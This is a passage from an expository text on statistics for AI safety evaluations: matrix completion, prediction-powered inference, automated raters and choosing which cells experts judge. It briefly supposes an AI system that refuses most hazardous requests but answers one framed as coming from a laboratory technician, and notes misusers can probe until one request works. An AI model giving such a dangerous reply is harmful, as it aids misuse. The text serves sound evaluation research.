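The models so far name their factors in advance. Low-rank completion instead looks for hidden factors in the table itself. A table has rank r if its entries have the form

M_ij = u_i1 v_j1 + … + u_ir v_jr,

where each row i has r numbers u and each column j has r numbers v. In a table of film ratings, one factor might be how violent a film is, multiplied by how much a viewer likes violence. The program doesn't need to know what the factors mean.

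The estimate of a missing rating depends on the model. Suppose judge A gives two items 2 and 4, and judge B gives the first item 3 and skips the second. In the severity model, B scores one point higher than A, so the missing rating is 5. If the matrix of ratings has rank 1, B scores one and a half times as high as A, so the missing rating is 6. If the rank can be 2, any value fits the known ratings.

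Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024), in *Robust Matrix Completion for Discrete Rating-Scale Data*, describe a widely used method called Soft-Impute, which minimises

½ Σ (X_ij − L_ij)² + λ‖L‖*.

The sum covers only the known ratings X, and L is the completed table. The last term penalizes the nuclear norm, which is the sum of L's singular values. These measure the strength of the table's hidden factors. The program starts with rough guesses in the blanks, splits the table into factors, reduces each factor's strength by a fixed amount and drops any factor whose strength falls below zero. It then fills the blanks with the new predictions and repeats until they stop changing. A larger λ leaves fewer factors. To choose λ, the analyst can hide some of the known ratings, say 10%, and see which value predicts them best.

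A table with m rows and n columns has

r(m + n − r)

free parameters at rank r. Each row and each column contributes r numbers, which makes r(m + n), but r² of these are redundant. At rank 1, for instance, doubling all the row numbers and halving all the column numbers changes nothing, so one number is redundant.

### The table of 240 cells

With the six judges as rows and the 240 cells as columns, a rank-1 model needs 6 + 240 − 1 = 245 parameters, but there are only 120 answers. Completion from this pattern alone therefore fails, whatever software is used. If nobody has judged a cell, its column is empty, and the parameter for that column could take any value.

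The assessors know more than this, because they built the cells from three factors. They can give each hazard area, kind of help, way of asking and judge an effect of its own and add the effects up. This takes one overall level plus 7 + 5 + 4 + 5 effects, or 22 parameters. (Each factor needs one fewer than its number of options, since effects are relative to a baseline.) Other arrangements fall in between:

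| Model | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| Separate effects of area, help, way of asking and judge | 22 |
| Rank 1, with 8 areas as rows and 30 requests as columns, plus judges | 42 |
| Separate effects, plus every combination of two factors among area, help and way of asking | 105 |
| Rank 1, with 6 judges as rows and 240 cells as columns | 245 |
| Rank 2, with the same rows and columns | 488 |

Having fewer parameters than answers is necessary but not sufficient. Because the panel falls into at least two groups, the data can't determine all 22 effects without an anchor. Yes-or-no answers also carry little information. If 20% of replies are dangerous, about 24 of the 120 answers will be "dangerous", or roughly one per parameter. In an area with ten answers, the estimated share of dangerous replies has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, even if the judges make no mistakes.

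The 22-parameter model also assumes that each factor has the same effect whatever it is combined with. If claiming a professional need makes replies more dangerous, it must do so equally for viruses and power grids. AI systems may not behave this way. A system might refuse every request about viruses and every request from a supposed professional, except when a self-described laboratory technician asks for help with a failed virus culture.

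Suppose this is the only dangerous cell of the 240. If specialists cover half the cells, there is an even chance that none of them sees it, in which case every answer and every prediction will be "safe". Even if specialists judged all 240 cells correctly, the best-fitting sum of effects for area, help and way of asking would give this cell a danger of only 17/240, or about 7%. This is because the model treats the exception as noise and spreads it over neighbouring cells.

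This hardly affects an average, since one cell in 240 is 0.4%. But someone who wants to misuse the system can try many requests and needs only one to work. The cells that matter most for safety are therefore the ones the model predicts worst.

Adding every combination of two factors raises the number of parameters to 105, which leaves only 15 of the 120 answers to spare. The model still could not represent the virus example, which depends on a particular combination of area, kind of help and way of asking. Including such three-way effects would add another 140 parameters, too many to estimate from 120 answers.

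### When completion can recover a table

Classical results show that a program can recover a low-rank table exactly from a random sample of noise-free entries, if there are enough entries and they are spread over the whole table. Every row and column needs at least one entry, and covering them all by random sampling takes more entries than the number of parameters alone would suggest. If each answer falls in a random column of a table with 100 columns, it takes about 519 answers on average to reach every column at least once.

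The known entries must also connect the rows and columns. The logarithm of each entry in a rank-1 table of positive numbers is the sum of a row effect and a column effect, so separate blocks of known entries cause the same ambiguity as separate groups of judges.

Another condition, incoherence, requires that the hidden factors not be concentrated in a few rows or columns. This is needed because a table that is zero except for one cell has rank 1, the lowest rank a non-zero table can have, but nobody can recover it without seeing that cell. The ratings of the system with one dangerous reply form such a table, so the classical guarantees, which assume incoherence, don't apply to it.

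Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Matrix Completion from Ultra-Sparse Samples*, study the case where each row has fewer known entries than the rank, which makes accurate completion impossible. With rank 3, for example, each row has three unknown numbers, but two ratings give only two equations, even if the analyst knows all the column numbers exactly.

Some averages are still recoverable. For any two columns, the program finds the rows where both entries are known, multiplies the two ratings in each row and averages the products. Zhang and colleagues prove that if entries are missing at random, this estimate is unbiased for any pair that appears together at least once. A low-rank model then estimates the averages for the other pairs. On Amazon reviews, with 54 million users and 48 million products, the error in these averages was 59% lower than with existing methods. The averages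 show which products the same people tend to like, but not what a particular person thinks of a particular product.

Estimating missing ratings from the pattern of known ones requires a table with many more rows than columns. The assessors could treat the 240 cells as rows and the six judges as columns, and learn how closely the judges' ratings correlate. But the ratings are not missing at random, and at least 11 of the 15 pairs of judges would never rate the same cell.

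### Pairwise votes on AI models

Low-rank methods have worked well on evaluations with far more data. Arena is a website where people compare replies from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, treat these votes as clues to a hidden table of ability scores, with models as rows and kinds of task as columns. A tensor is a table with more than two dimensions, which allows for further factors such as language. On a given task, the probability that people prefer model a to model b is

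1 / (1 + e^−(T_a − T_b)),

where T_a and T_b are the two models' scores on that task. Votes reveal only differences, so adding the same number to every model's score on a task changes nothing. Li and colleagues fix the scale by making the scores on each task add up to zero, which is another form of anchoring.

One simulation had 200 models, 200 tasks and 60,000 votes, with a true rank of 5. Each task had about 300 votes for 19,900 possible pairs of models. Estimating each task separately gave an overall error four times the size of the scores. Sharing information across tasks reduced the error to 0.41 times their size.

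In real Arena data covering 30 models, 10 categories and 81,150 votes, three hidden factors explained about 95% of the variation in the scores. When the researchers used only 20% of the votes, separate estimates varied 1.24 times as much as low-rank ones. With 2% of the votes, they varied 5.5 times as much. At 2%, however, intervals that should have contained the reference value 95% of the time did so only 91.5% of the time.

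The advantage disappears when data are plentiful. In *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026), the researchers tried to identify the top five models in each category:

| Share of votes used | Error, low-rank | Error, separate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.577 | 0.654 |
| 10% | 0.364 | 0.427 |
| 50% | 0.221 | 0.198 |

The categories are not exactly low-rank, so the assumption introduces an error that more votes don't remove. The comparison also somewhat favours separate estimates, because the reference ranking came from separate estimates on the full data.

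*Low Rank for Rank* points out that a low average error can hide large errors in a few rows or columns. It therefore re-estimates each model and each task individually after the first fit, and marks a ranking as unresolved if the data don't settle it. In a simulation with 50 models, 50 tasks and 16,000 votes, the low-rank method correctly settled 29% of the time whether a randomly chosen model belonged in the top ten, compared with 8% for separate estimates. A model's range of possible ranks still covered about 37 of the 50 places on average.

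That simulation had about 34 votes per free parameter. The six specialists provide about five answers per parameter for the simplest model in the table and about one for the model with two-factor combinations. The assessors should therefore expect many cells to remain unresolved, and should report those cells as unresolved.

### One judge per sample

In *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025) worked with a panel about as small as the one in the example. They wanted to find which AI model could best stand in for experts in COBOL, an old programming language that few people still know well. Six AI models had explained the same 25 COBOL programs, and seven experts rated the explanations from 1 to 7. Only one expert rated the explanations of each program, so the researchers could not measure agreement between experts.

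The SparseAlign method first ranks the six models by average score and treats small differences as ties. It then breaks each tie with a vote, in which each expert's vote goes to the model they scored higher and experts who rated more programs get more weight. Two models tied at 5.08, and the vote went 56% to 44%. One expert, who had rated ten programs, supplied 40 of the winner's 56 percentage points. The 12-point margin is the method's measure of confidence in that preference.

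SparseAlign then compares each automated rater with this ranking and with the experts' average scores. Two real AI raters scored 0.76 and 0.74. Random ratings scored 0.59, and a lightly altered copy of the experts' ratings scored 0.87, so the useful range of scores is narrow.

Each expert rated nearly all the models on the same programs, so a severe expert lowered all the models' scores together and the comparison between models stayed fair. But the method also compares the experts' average scores with the automated rater's, so a severe panel would make a sound automated rater look too generous.

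The method's confidence figures are less convincing. It gives a preference full confidence if the two averages differ by more than the threshold for a tie, about 0.23 points. One such pair had averages of 5.08 and 4.80. The standard error of that difference, calculated from the published ratings, is about 0.29, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

This design can compare AI systems fairly, but it doesn't predict the missing ratings. An automated rater could supply them, but its errors would then need correcting.

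### When specialists choose their own questions

Completion methods usually assume that the known entries are a random sample. Archimbaud and colleagues note that this is often false for ratings, since people mostly watch films they expect to like and skip survey questions they find confusing or inappropriate. Their simulations imitate this by removing 40% of the ratings for the most popular item and 99% for the least popular one.

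Specialists who choose their own cells may do something similar. Suppose 48 of the 240 replies are dangerous, and specialists are half as likely to answer a dangerous cell as a safe one. If they answer 120 cells, about 13 of them (11%) will be dangerous. A model that extends this pattern to the 120 blank cells will predict that about 11% of those are dangerous too, when about 29% are.

The usual check, hiding some known answers and predicting them, would not reveal the problem because the hidden answers come from the same biased selection as the rest. The model can predict them very well and still be badly wrong about the cells that specialists avoided.

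Reweighting works only if the assessors know enough about how the selection happened. In one simulation, Li and colleagues made some tasks and models about ten times as likely to appear as others. After they corrected for this, their 95% intervals contained the true score about 94% of the time, even when the program had to estimate how likely each comparison was. But the chance of appearing depended only on the task and the models, not on which model would win, and no comparison had zero probability. Neither condition would hold if specialists avoided dangerous replies and never chose certain kinds of cell.

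Random assignment within each specialist's areas avoids most of this problem, but a specialist may still decline to rate a cell. The assessors should record the refusal and the reason, and keep that cell separate from cells nobody was asked to rate. If a specialist read the reply and left the cell blank, that may be a warning, but a completion program would treat the blank like any other gap.

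## Correcting automated ratings with a few expert labels

An AI model can rate every output in a large evaluation, including those that no expert has time to read. But automated raters make systematic mistakes. In the chemical and biological test that Jin and colleagues studied, one automated rater scored outputs about 20 points higher than the experts did. If the assessors fill the gaps in their table with such ratings, they add the rater's bias to their results. They can measure that bias and subtract it by using a small number of expert labels on the same outputs.

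### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops the general method. For a simple average, it is the same as the difference estimator from survey statistics.

Let Y be the expert's rating of an output and f the automated one. Since Y = f − (f − Y) for every output, the averages obey

average of Y = average of f − average of (f − Y).

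The first average on the right needs no experts, so the assessors can calculate it over all N outputs. The second is the rater's average error, which they estimate from the n outputs that experts have also judged. The corrected estimate is

(1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ (f − Y).

Suppose an automated rater passes 90% of 1,000 outputs, and experts judge a random 50 of them. On those 50, the rater passes 92% and the experts pass 80%. The rater is therefore about 12 points too lenient, and the corrected estimate is 90 − 12 = 78%.

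The estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the automated rater is. If the rater passed everything, the corrected estimate would be 100 − 20 = 80%, the same as the experts' own figure.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for this correction. The labelled outputs must be a random sample of all the outputs, the automated rater must have the information it needs to rate every output, and it must not have learned from the labels used to measure its error. If it has learned from them, it will do better on those outputs than on the rest, and the confidence interval will be too narrow. The method also treats the experts' labels as correct. If an area has only one specialist and that specialist misses a danger, the correction pulls the estimate towards the same mistake.

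### What sets the width of the interval

An approximate 95% interval is the corrected estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(σ²_(f−Y)/n + σ²_f/N),

where σ²_(f−Y) is the variance of the rater's errors and σ²_f is the variance of its ratings. When N is large, the first term dominates, so more automated ratings barely help. What matters is how much the errors vary from one output to another. A rater that is always exactly ten points too high is as useful as a perfect one.

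The table compares three raters in the example. Each passes 46 of the 50 labelled outputs, while the experts pass 40. The first rater's only mistakes are passing six bad outputs. One of the others fails one good output and passes seven bad ones, and the other fails two good outputs and passes eight bad ones.

| Disagreements with the experts | Margin of error, plain correction | Margin of error, tuned correction |
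|---|---|---|
| 6 of 50 | ±9.2 points | ±9.1 points |
| 8 of 50 | ±10.7 points | ±10.2 points |
| 10 of 50 | ±12.1 points | ±10.8 points |

The 50 expert labels alone give a margin of ±11.1 points. The best of the three automated raters reduces it by 17%, to ±9.2, while the worst increases it under the plain correction. Even with unlimited automated ratings, the best rater's margin would only fall to ±9.0.

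*PPI++* (2023), a follow-up paper, introduced the tuned correction, which multiplies the automated ratings by a weight λ. This weight is near 1 for an informative rater and near 0 for a useless one, and the program estimates it from the labelled outputs. For the rater with ten disagreements, λ is about 0.33 and the estimate is 79.3%, close to the experts' 80%. In large samples, the tuned interval is never wider than the one from expert labels alone.

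Automated ratings can help less with the 240 cells, because the experts can already answer half of them. If the 120 answered cells are a random half and the automated rater is as good as the best one in the table, the standard error of the average falls from 2.6 points to about 2.1.

### An average, not a verdict on each output

If the rater's only mistakes are passing outputs that should fail, the correction in the example implies that about 120 of its 900 passes are wrong, but it doesn't identify which ones. The 12-point correction applies only to the overall pass rate, so the rater's verdict on each output is as reliable as it was before. The formula for rejections in partitioned supervision has the same limitation.

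The correction can also be right overall but wrong for every group of outputs. Suppose the rater is 24 points too lenient on half of the outputs and accurate on the other half. Its average error is 12 points, and subtracting 12 from every rating leaves the first half 12 points too high and the second half 12 points too low. The assessors could correct each hazard area separately, but 50 labels spread over eight areas give only about six per area.

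### When the labelled outputs are not a random sample

Suppose 700 of the 1,000 outputs are simple and 300 are technical, and the rater's only mistake is to pass 120 bad technical outputs. The true pass rate is then 78%. A random sample of 50 would contain about 15 technical outputs and about six mistakes, which gives the right correction of 12 points.

If the experts choose which outputs to label and mostly pick simple ones, the 50 might contain only five technical outputs and two mistakes. The correction then shrinks to 4 points and the estimate rises to 86%. Because the experts have seen fewer mistakes, the interval also narrows, to about 80% to 92%, and excludes the true value.

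The assessors can repair this if they know what governed the choice. Each labelled technical output stands for 300/5 = 60 technical outputs, so the two mistakes stand for 120, and the correction is 12 points again. The general formula is the doubly robust estimator, which averages

f + R(Y − f)/π

over all outputs. R is 1 if an expert judged the output and 0 if not, and π is the probability that an expert would judge it. If π is the same for every output, this is prediction-powered inference again. The name refers to a form of insurance. In large samples, the estimate is right if the probabilities are right, even if the predictions are poor. It is also right if the predictions are right on average for each kind of output, even if the probabilities are wrong.

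The weighting makes the estimate less precise. Two mistakes among five technical outputs are weak evidence about 300, and the margin of error is now roughly 13 points. If experts never judge a certain kind of output, π is zero for that kind and no weight can correct for the missing labels.

Weighting is not enough if the experts skipped the technical outputs that looked worst. In tests on housing data, Song and colleagues found that every method they tried was biased when the chance of a value being missing depended on the value itself. This included an analysis of the labelled data alone, so the bias does not come from the automated ratings, and adding them does not remove it.

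Sometimes the rater's error rates carry over between samples even though the share of bad outputs does not. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between groups of outputs. In the simplest version, suppose the rater passes every good output and 60% of bad ones, as the best rater in the table did. If it passes 90% overall, the share p of good outputs must satisfy p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.9, so p is 75%. The difference from 78% is well within the margin of error. This works even if the experts labelled far too many bad outputs, as long as those were no easier or harder for the rater to spot than other bad outputs.

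### Several ratings from one person

The intervals so far treat ratings as independent. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) studies ratings that come in clusters, such as several from one user, when some are missing. A user in a generous mood rates everything higher, so ten ratings from that user provide less information than ten from different people.

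Their remedy keeps the doubly robust estimate but changes how its margin of error is calculated. It adds up the contributions within each cluster and measures how much the totals vary between clusters. For the six specialists with 20 answers each, a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers would multiply the variance by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 120 answers would be worth about 41 independent ones.

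Zeng and colleagues tested this on 81,937 messages from 9,808 conversations that people had rated for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity, treating each conversation as a cluster. The researchers hid some of the ratings, with a probability that depended on features such as the message's content and language, and tried to recover the true averages. Simple averages of the remaining ratings were biased, and their intervals did not contain the true averages. The doubly robust estimates were closer. For humour, their interval contained the true average only when it allowed for clustering. Because the researchers created the gaps themselves, they knew that the gaps depended only on information available to the program.

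The guarantee requires many clusters, because the square of the largest cluster's size must be small compared with the total number of observations. Six specialists with 20 answers each give a ratio of 400/120, or about 3.3. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 200 specialists. With six, the assessors can still learn from the calculation that their interval is too narrow, but they cannot use it to get a reliable one.

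### CollabEval

Predictions can also come from the scores of other AI systems. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) arranges scores in a table with AI models as rows and prompts as columns. Earlier models have scores for most prompts, but new models have scores for only a few. Low-rank completion predicts the missing scores, and the correction then removes any bias this introduces. Prompts without a score for the new model add almost no work, since nobody has to run the model on them.

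The completion program learns from the same scores that should measure its error, which is the problem that Song and colleagues warn about. The solution comes from *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023):

1. Divide the scored prompts at random into ten groups, or folds.
2. Hide the new models' scores for one fold, complete the table from everything else, and repeat for each fold.
3. For each score that a new model really has, use the prediction made while that score was hidden. For each missing score, average the ten predictions.
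4. Average the predictions over all prompts, and add the average gap between the real and predicted scores.

The intervals are valid in large samples even if the table is not low-rank, provided that the prompts are a random selection and the completion program settles down as data accumulate. A poor completion only makes them wider. Fisch and colleagues tested the method on five datasets:

| Dataset | Task | AI systems | Source of the scores |
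|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Following instructions | 17 new, 204 earlier | An AI model |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions | 6 new, 102 earlier | Answer key |
| AQA | Answering with evidence | 21, two at a time treated as new | Automated check that the evidence supports the answer |
| WMT24++ | Translation into 55 languages | 15, two at a time treated as new | Automated translation metric |
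| SWE-bench | Fixing software bugs | 12, one or two at a time treated as new | Success of the fix |

When only a small share of prompts had scores for the new models, the intervals for the models' average scores were over 20% narrower on average than intervals based on those scores alone. On AQA, the reduction was over 30%, about the same as doubling the number of scores would give. With half of the prompts scored, the typical reduction was 10% to 20%. The intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time, as intended. Filling in the missing scores without a correction sometimes gave a larger error than using only the existing scores.

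The average reduction also exceeded 30% for differences between two new models, but part of this came from scoring both models on the same prompts, which helps even without completion.

None of the five datasets used expert ratings. To use the method on the 240 cells, the assessors would need expert judgments of earlier AI systems on the same cells. A team that assesses each new system with the same table could collect these judgments over time, but it would have none for its first assessment.

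### Tensor factorisation with automated raters

Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, try to predict what people would think of each individual output. They add a third dimension to the table, so that it has models, prompts and raters, with all the human raters together as one slice. The value that rater r sees in model m's reply to prompt p is

Σ Θ_ml A_pl Γ_rl,

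summed over ten hidden factors l. Θ describes the models, A the prompts and Γ the raters.

The program first learns all the model and prompt factors from automated ratings alone. It then freezes them and uses the human labels only to estimate how much people care about each factor. Suppose some automated raters mostly reward length and others mostly reward accuracy. The first stage estimates how long and how accurate each model's replies tend to be. The human labels may then show that people value accuracy and dislike length. On a five-point scale, this second stage fits only 14 parameters, made up of ten weights and four cutoffs between ratings.

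The researchers used three benchmarks:

| | Gecko | BigGen Bench | LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Images from text | Text, rated on five levels | Text, votes between two replies |
| AI models compared | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Human labels available | About 18,000 | 2,780 | Nearly 5,000 |
| Automated raters | 8 | 15 | 24 |

On all three, the method predicted held-out human ratings better than models trained only on human labels. The advantage was smallest on Gecko when human labels were plentiful, because each prompt there had several of them.

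With 10% of the labels on Gecko, fewer than two per prompt, the method found that the image model Imagen was worse than SDXL on one category of counting prompts, but it could not tell which was better on prompts that combine several objects. With 10% of the labels on BigGen Bench, fewer than one for every two prompts, it found GPT-3.5-Turbo clearly better than Llama-2-13b on many reasoning prompts but could not tell which was better on many safety prompts.

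On LMArena, with all the human labels, the method rated Llama-3.3-70b significantly better than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 8% of prompts. Most of those prompts had never been given to both models. Some of these results may be due to chance, because 95% intervals for thousands of prompts will produce some false differences.

The intervals are less dependable than those of prediction-powered inference. The standard intervals treat the factors from the first stage as exact, which is reasonable only when automated ratings far outnumber human ones. In simulations with 100 prompts and 100 human labels, 95% intervals contained the true value 97% of the time. With 500 of each, they contained it only 85% to 92% of the time. The additional human labels made the intervals narrower, but errors in the first stage had shifted the values they were centered on.

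A slower method, which repeats both stages on simulated data, raised coverage to between 93% and 99%, but its intervals were 15% to 24% wider. The program can then adjust the frozen factors to fit the human labels. This optional step can improve predictions, but neither kind of interval is valid if it is used.

Finding the most dangerous cell requires all the intervals to be correct at once, which is much harder. In one simulated setting, even the slower method's wider intervals, made for this purpose, were all correct only 64% of the time instead of 95%.

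These simulations also used data generated from the model itself. Real ratings may not follow ten factors, and if they don't, the method can't correct the resulting error for a single output. If every automated rater misses the danger in a reply about a failed virus culture, the first stage won't capture it, and no choice of human weights can recover it. The method also treats people as one rater, which is a problem for a panel of specialists who differ in severity.

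### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much expert effort an automated rater can save when the goal is an average. If ρ is the correlation between the expert's and the rater's pass-or-fail verdicts, each expert label can become worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, even with unlimited automated ratings. For the best rater in the earlier table, ρ² is 0.35, so 50 labels are worth at most 77.

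They then consider a rater that is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it judges. Such a rater makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad outputs, so ρ² cannot exceed one half and the rater can at most double the value of the expert labels. Suppose the model and the rater are each right on 90% of questions. At best, the rater flags every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones, so ρ² is 0.44 and each expert label is worth 1.8 labels without the rater. At worst, it passes every answer, which provides no information even though it agrees with the experts 90% of the time.

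The theorem covers unbiased estimates from a random sample of outputs with yes-or-no verdicts. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for prediction-powered inference when the rater gives probabilities. In their tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the possible gain from yes-or-no verdicts was often well below a factor of two. It exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7b. The models they tested are now old, but the limit is mathematical and also applies to current ones.

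A rater that is more accurate than the model it judges can exceed this limit. If it makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the maximum gain is a factor of eight. Such accuracy is plausible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is enough data to train a specialised rater. Dividing the outputs into groups and correcting the ratings for each group separately can also help, though in the researchers' tests this rarely gained more than a factor of two over dividing them without an automated rater.

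In a safety assessment, the same algebra means that the rarer dangerous replies are, the more closely an automated rater must agree with the experts. If 20% of replies are dangerous, the rater must disagree with the experts on fewer than 20% of cells to have any chance of more than doubling the value of their answers. If 2% are dangerous, it must disagree on fewer than 2%, so a rater with 97% agreement may still save less than half of the expert work.

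### Automated raters that share errors

Using several automated raters helps only if they make different mistakes. If five raters are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 5.8% of the time. If they all fail on the same outputs, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time. When scores are averaged instead and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is less accurate than two independent raters.

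We have good reason to expect AI raters to share errors. Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that AI raters tend to prefer longer replies and replies with lists, whatever their quality. The nine AI models that rated hateful comments for Sachdeva and Boudol also shared an error. They agreed well about calls for violence but set a much higher bar than people did.

Giving one AI model several roles may add even less variety. Maia Polo and colleagues built all their raters for Gecko and LMArena from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, by varying the instructions and criteria. Their method also worked on BigGen Bench, where the 15 raters came from several model families, so the results do not depend on using a single model. But neither kind of panel was tested on questions that need rare expertise.

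Their simulation of shared bias is more encouraging than the arithmetic of majority votes. It had 20 automated raters that all measured something different from what people cared about. As long as the raters differed enough from each other, the method recovered human ratings as well as it did with an unbiased panel, because it could use the human labels to reweight them. The error grew only when the raters were both near-copies of each other and out of line with people, and at worst it roughly doubled. Shared leniency did no harm, because the cutoffs adjust for it. But the simulation assumed that a diverse panel picks up everything people care about, which is doubtful for a hazard that only one or two specialists understand.

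Errors shared across the panel do not bias the average in prediction-powered inference, because the expert labels measure the whole panel's error directly. These shared errors only reduce the gain in precision. They do much more harm if the assessors accept a unanimous panel's rating as final for a cell that no expert has judged.

The assessors can check whether raters make the same errors on the outputs that experts have labelled. If two raters each get six of 50 outputs wrong and their errors are independent, they should share fewer than one error on average. If they share five, the second rater adds almost no information to the first.

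## Choosing which questions to ask and bounding the rest

A few expert labels can correct an automated rater's average, but the assessors would rather have a specialist's answer for a single blank cell. They have 120 answers for 240 cells, so they must choose which cells to ask about and then work out what they can say about the rest.

### The value of an answer

A question is worth asking only if its answer might change a decision. The value of information is the expected loss from the best decision now, minus the expected loss from the best decision after hearing the answer.

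Suppose a developer decides for each cell whether to block the system's replies. Allowing a dangerous reply causes a loss of 10 units and blocking a safe one causes a loss of 1, so blocking is better whenever the probability of danger is above 1/11, or about 9%. A specialist's verdict is right 90% of the time.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of danger | 20% | 60% |
| Best decision now | Block | Block |
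| Expected loss now | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Probability of danger if the specialist says "safe" | 2.7% | 14.3% |
| Best decision after "safe" | Allow | Block |
| Best decision after "dangerous" | Block | Block |
| Expected loss with the answer | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Value of the answer | 0.52 | 0 |

An answer about cell 2 is useless, since the developer would block the reply whatever the specialist said. But the developer would ask about cell 2 first if they started with the most uncertain cell, because 60% is closer to an even chance than 20% is.

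Asking two specialists can be useful even when asking only one has no value. If two specialists with independent errors both call cell 2 safe, the probability of danger falls to 1.8% and the developer allows the reply, so asking both is worth 0.26. A program that calculates the value of only the next question would never select the first one.

### Marformer

To calculate these values for a whole table, the assessors need the probability of each possible score in every blank cell, and they need to know how those probabilities would change after each possible answer. *Marformer* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to predict these probabilities from any set of known ratings.

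During training, the program hides a random 15% of the known ratings, predicts them from the others, and repeats this with different ratings hidden. The network also receives data on which ratings share an item, a judge or a criterion, so it can learn that two judges' ratings of one item tend to agree and apply this to items that were not in the training data.

To choose the next question, a program would calculate how each possible answer to each candidate question would change the predictions, and from that the value of asking it. It would ask the question with the most value relative to its cost and stop when no question was worth its cost. Singh and colleagues describe this procedure, but their experiments test only the predictions.

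They measured accuracy by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the true rating. Lower is better, and giving each of four ratings 25% scores 1.39. On artificial data with 50 judges, nine criteria and 4,000 items, Marformer scored 0.683. A statistical model that was given the form of the process that generated the data scored 0.600, but took more than 12 hours to run, compared with an estimated one hour for Marformer.

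The real data were 225 conversations between people and an AI system. Up to three of 24 human judges had rated each conversation on nine criteria, and an AI model had rated all of them. The task was to predict every human rating of 25 conversations from the AI ratings and what the network had learned from the others. After training on 175 conversations, Marformer scored 1.01, equivalent to giving the true rating a 37% probability each time. The statistical model scored 1.09, and a simple count of how often each judge gave each rating scored 1.11, or 33%.

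With only ten training conversations, Marformer scored 1.95, much worse than giving every rating the same probability. The simple count scored 1.38. Ten conversations had up to 270 human ratings, more than twice what the six specialists can provide.

A score that bad comes from being confidently wrong, which also makes the program choose questions badly. Suppose a cell has a 10% chance of being dangerous. With the costs in the example, a specialist's answer is worth about 0.7. If the network wrongly puts the chance at 1%, even a verdict of "dangerous" would raise that estimate only to 8.3%, still below the threshold for blocking. The program would then give the question a value of zero and never ask it. Because the assessors have so few answers, they should not let such a program choose their questions unaided.

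### Good labels or many labels

Assessors with a fixed budget could also buy many answers from less qualified people instead of a few from specialists. The closest experiments come from training AI models. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) priced a correct label at a notional $1 and a weak label from a small AI model at $0.10. They trained a larger model on the weak labels, then on the correct ones. The table shows the best mix for each budget, averaged over several tasks.

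| Budget | Share of labels that were weak | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Weak labels work better than good ones at the smallest budgets, which buy too few good labels to teach the model the task. A mixture of the two works best at medium budgets. At the largest budgets, there are enough good labels that adding weak ones doesn't help.

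Mallen and Belrose also tried using the good labels on the examples where the model was least sure. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a budget of $257 and made no difference at the two larger budgets. More capable models needed fewer labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a general test with only ten good labels, so weak labels did not help at any budget. Today's models are far more capable than any in the study, which favours using a few good labels.

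But these experiments measure how well a model learns, while the assessors want to measure danger, and cheap labels can also bias that estimate. Suppose 5% of replies are dangerous, and cheap judges catch 70% of these but also flag 10% of the safe ones. For $100, the assessors could buy either 1,000 cheap labels or 100 good ones. The cheap labels would give an estimate of about 13%, with a standard error of 1.1 points, and the good ones would give about 5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Buying more cheap labels would reduce the standard error, but the estimate would stay near 13% unless the assessors also bought some good labels to correct it.

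### Covering arrays

Software testers can use covering arrays to choose tests without needing probabilities. Choi, Kim and Oh (2011), in *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays*, define a covering array as a table with one row per test and one column per factor. In an array of strength 2, any two columns contain every possible pair of settings, and in an array of strength 3, any three columns contain every possible triple.

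Ten yes/no factors, A to J, make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, but six tests include every pair of settings:

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
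| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every factor is on in test 1 and in two of the other five tests, and no two factors have the same two. Any two factors therefore appear in all four on/off combinations. Both are on in test 1. Since their other tests differ, each is on in some test where the other is off. Together they are on in at most four of tests 2 to 6, so both are off in at least one.

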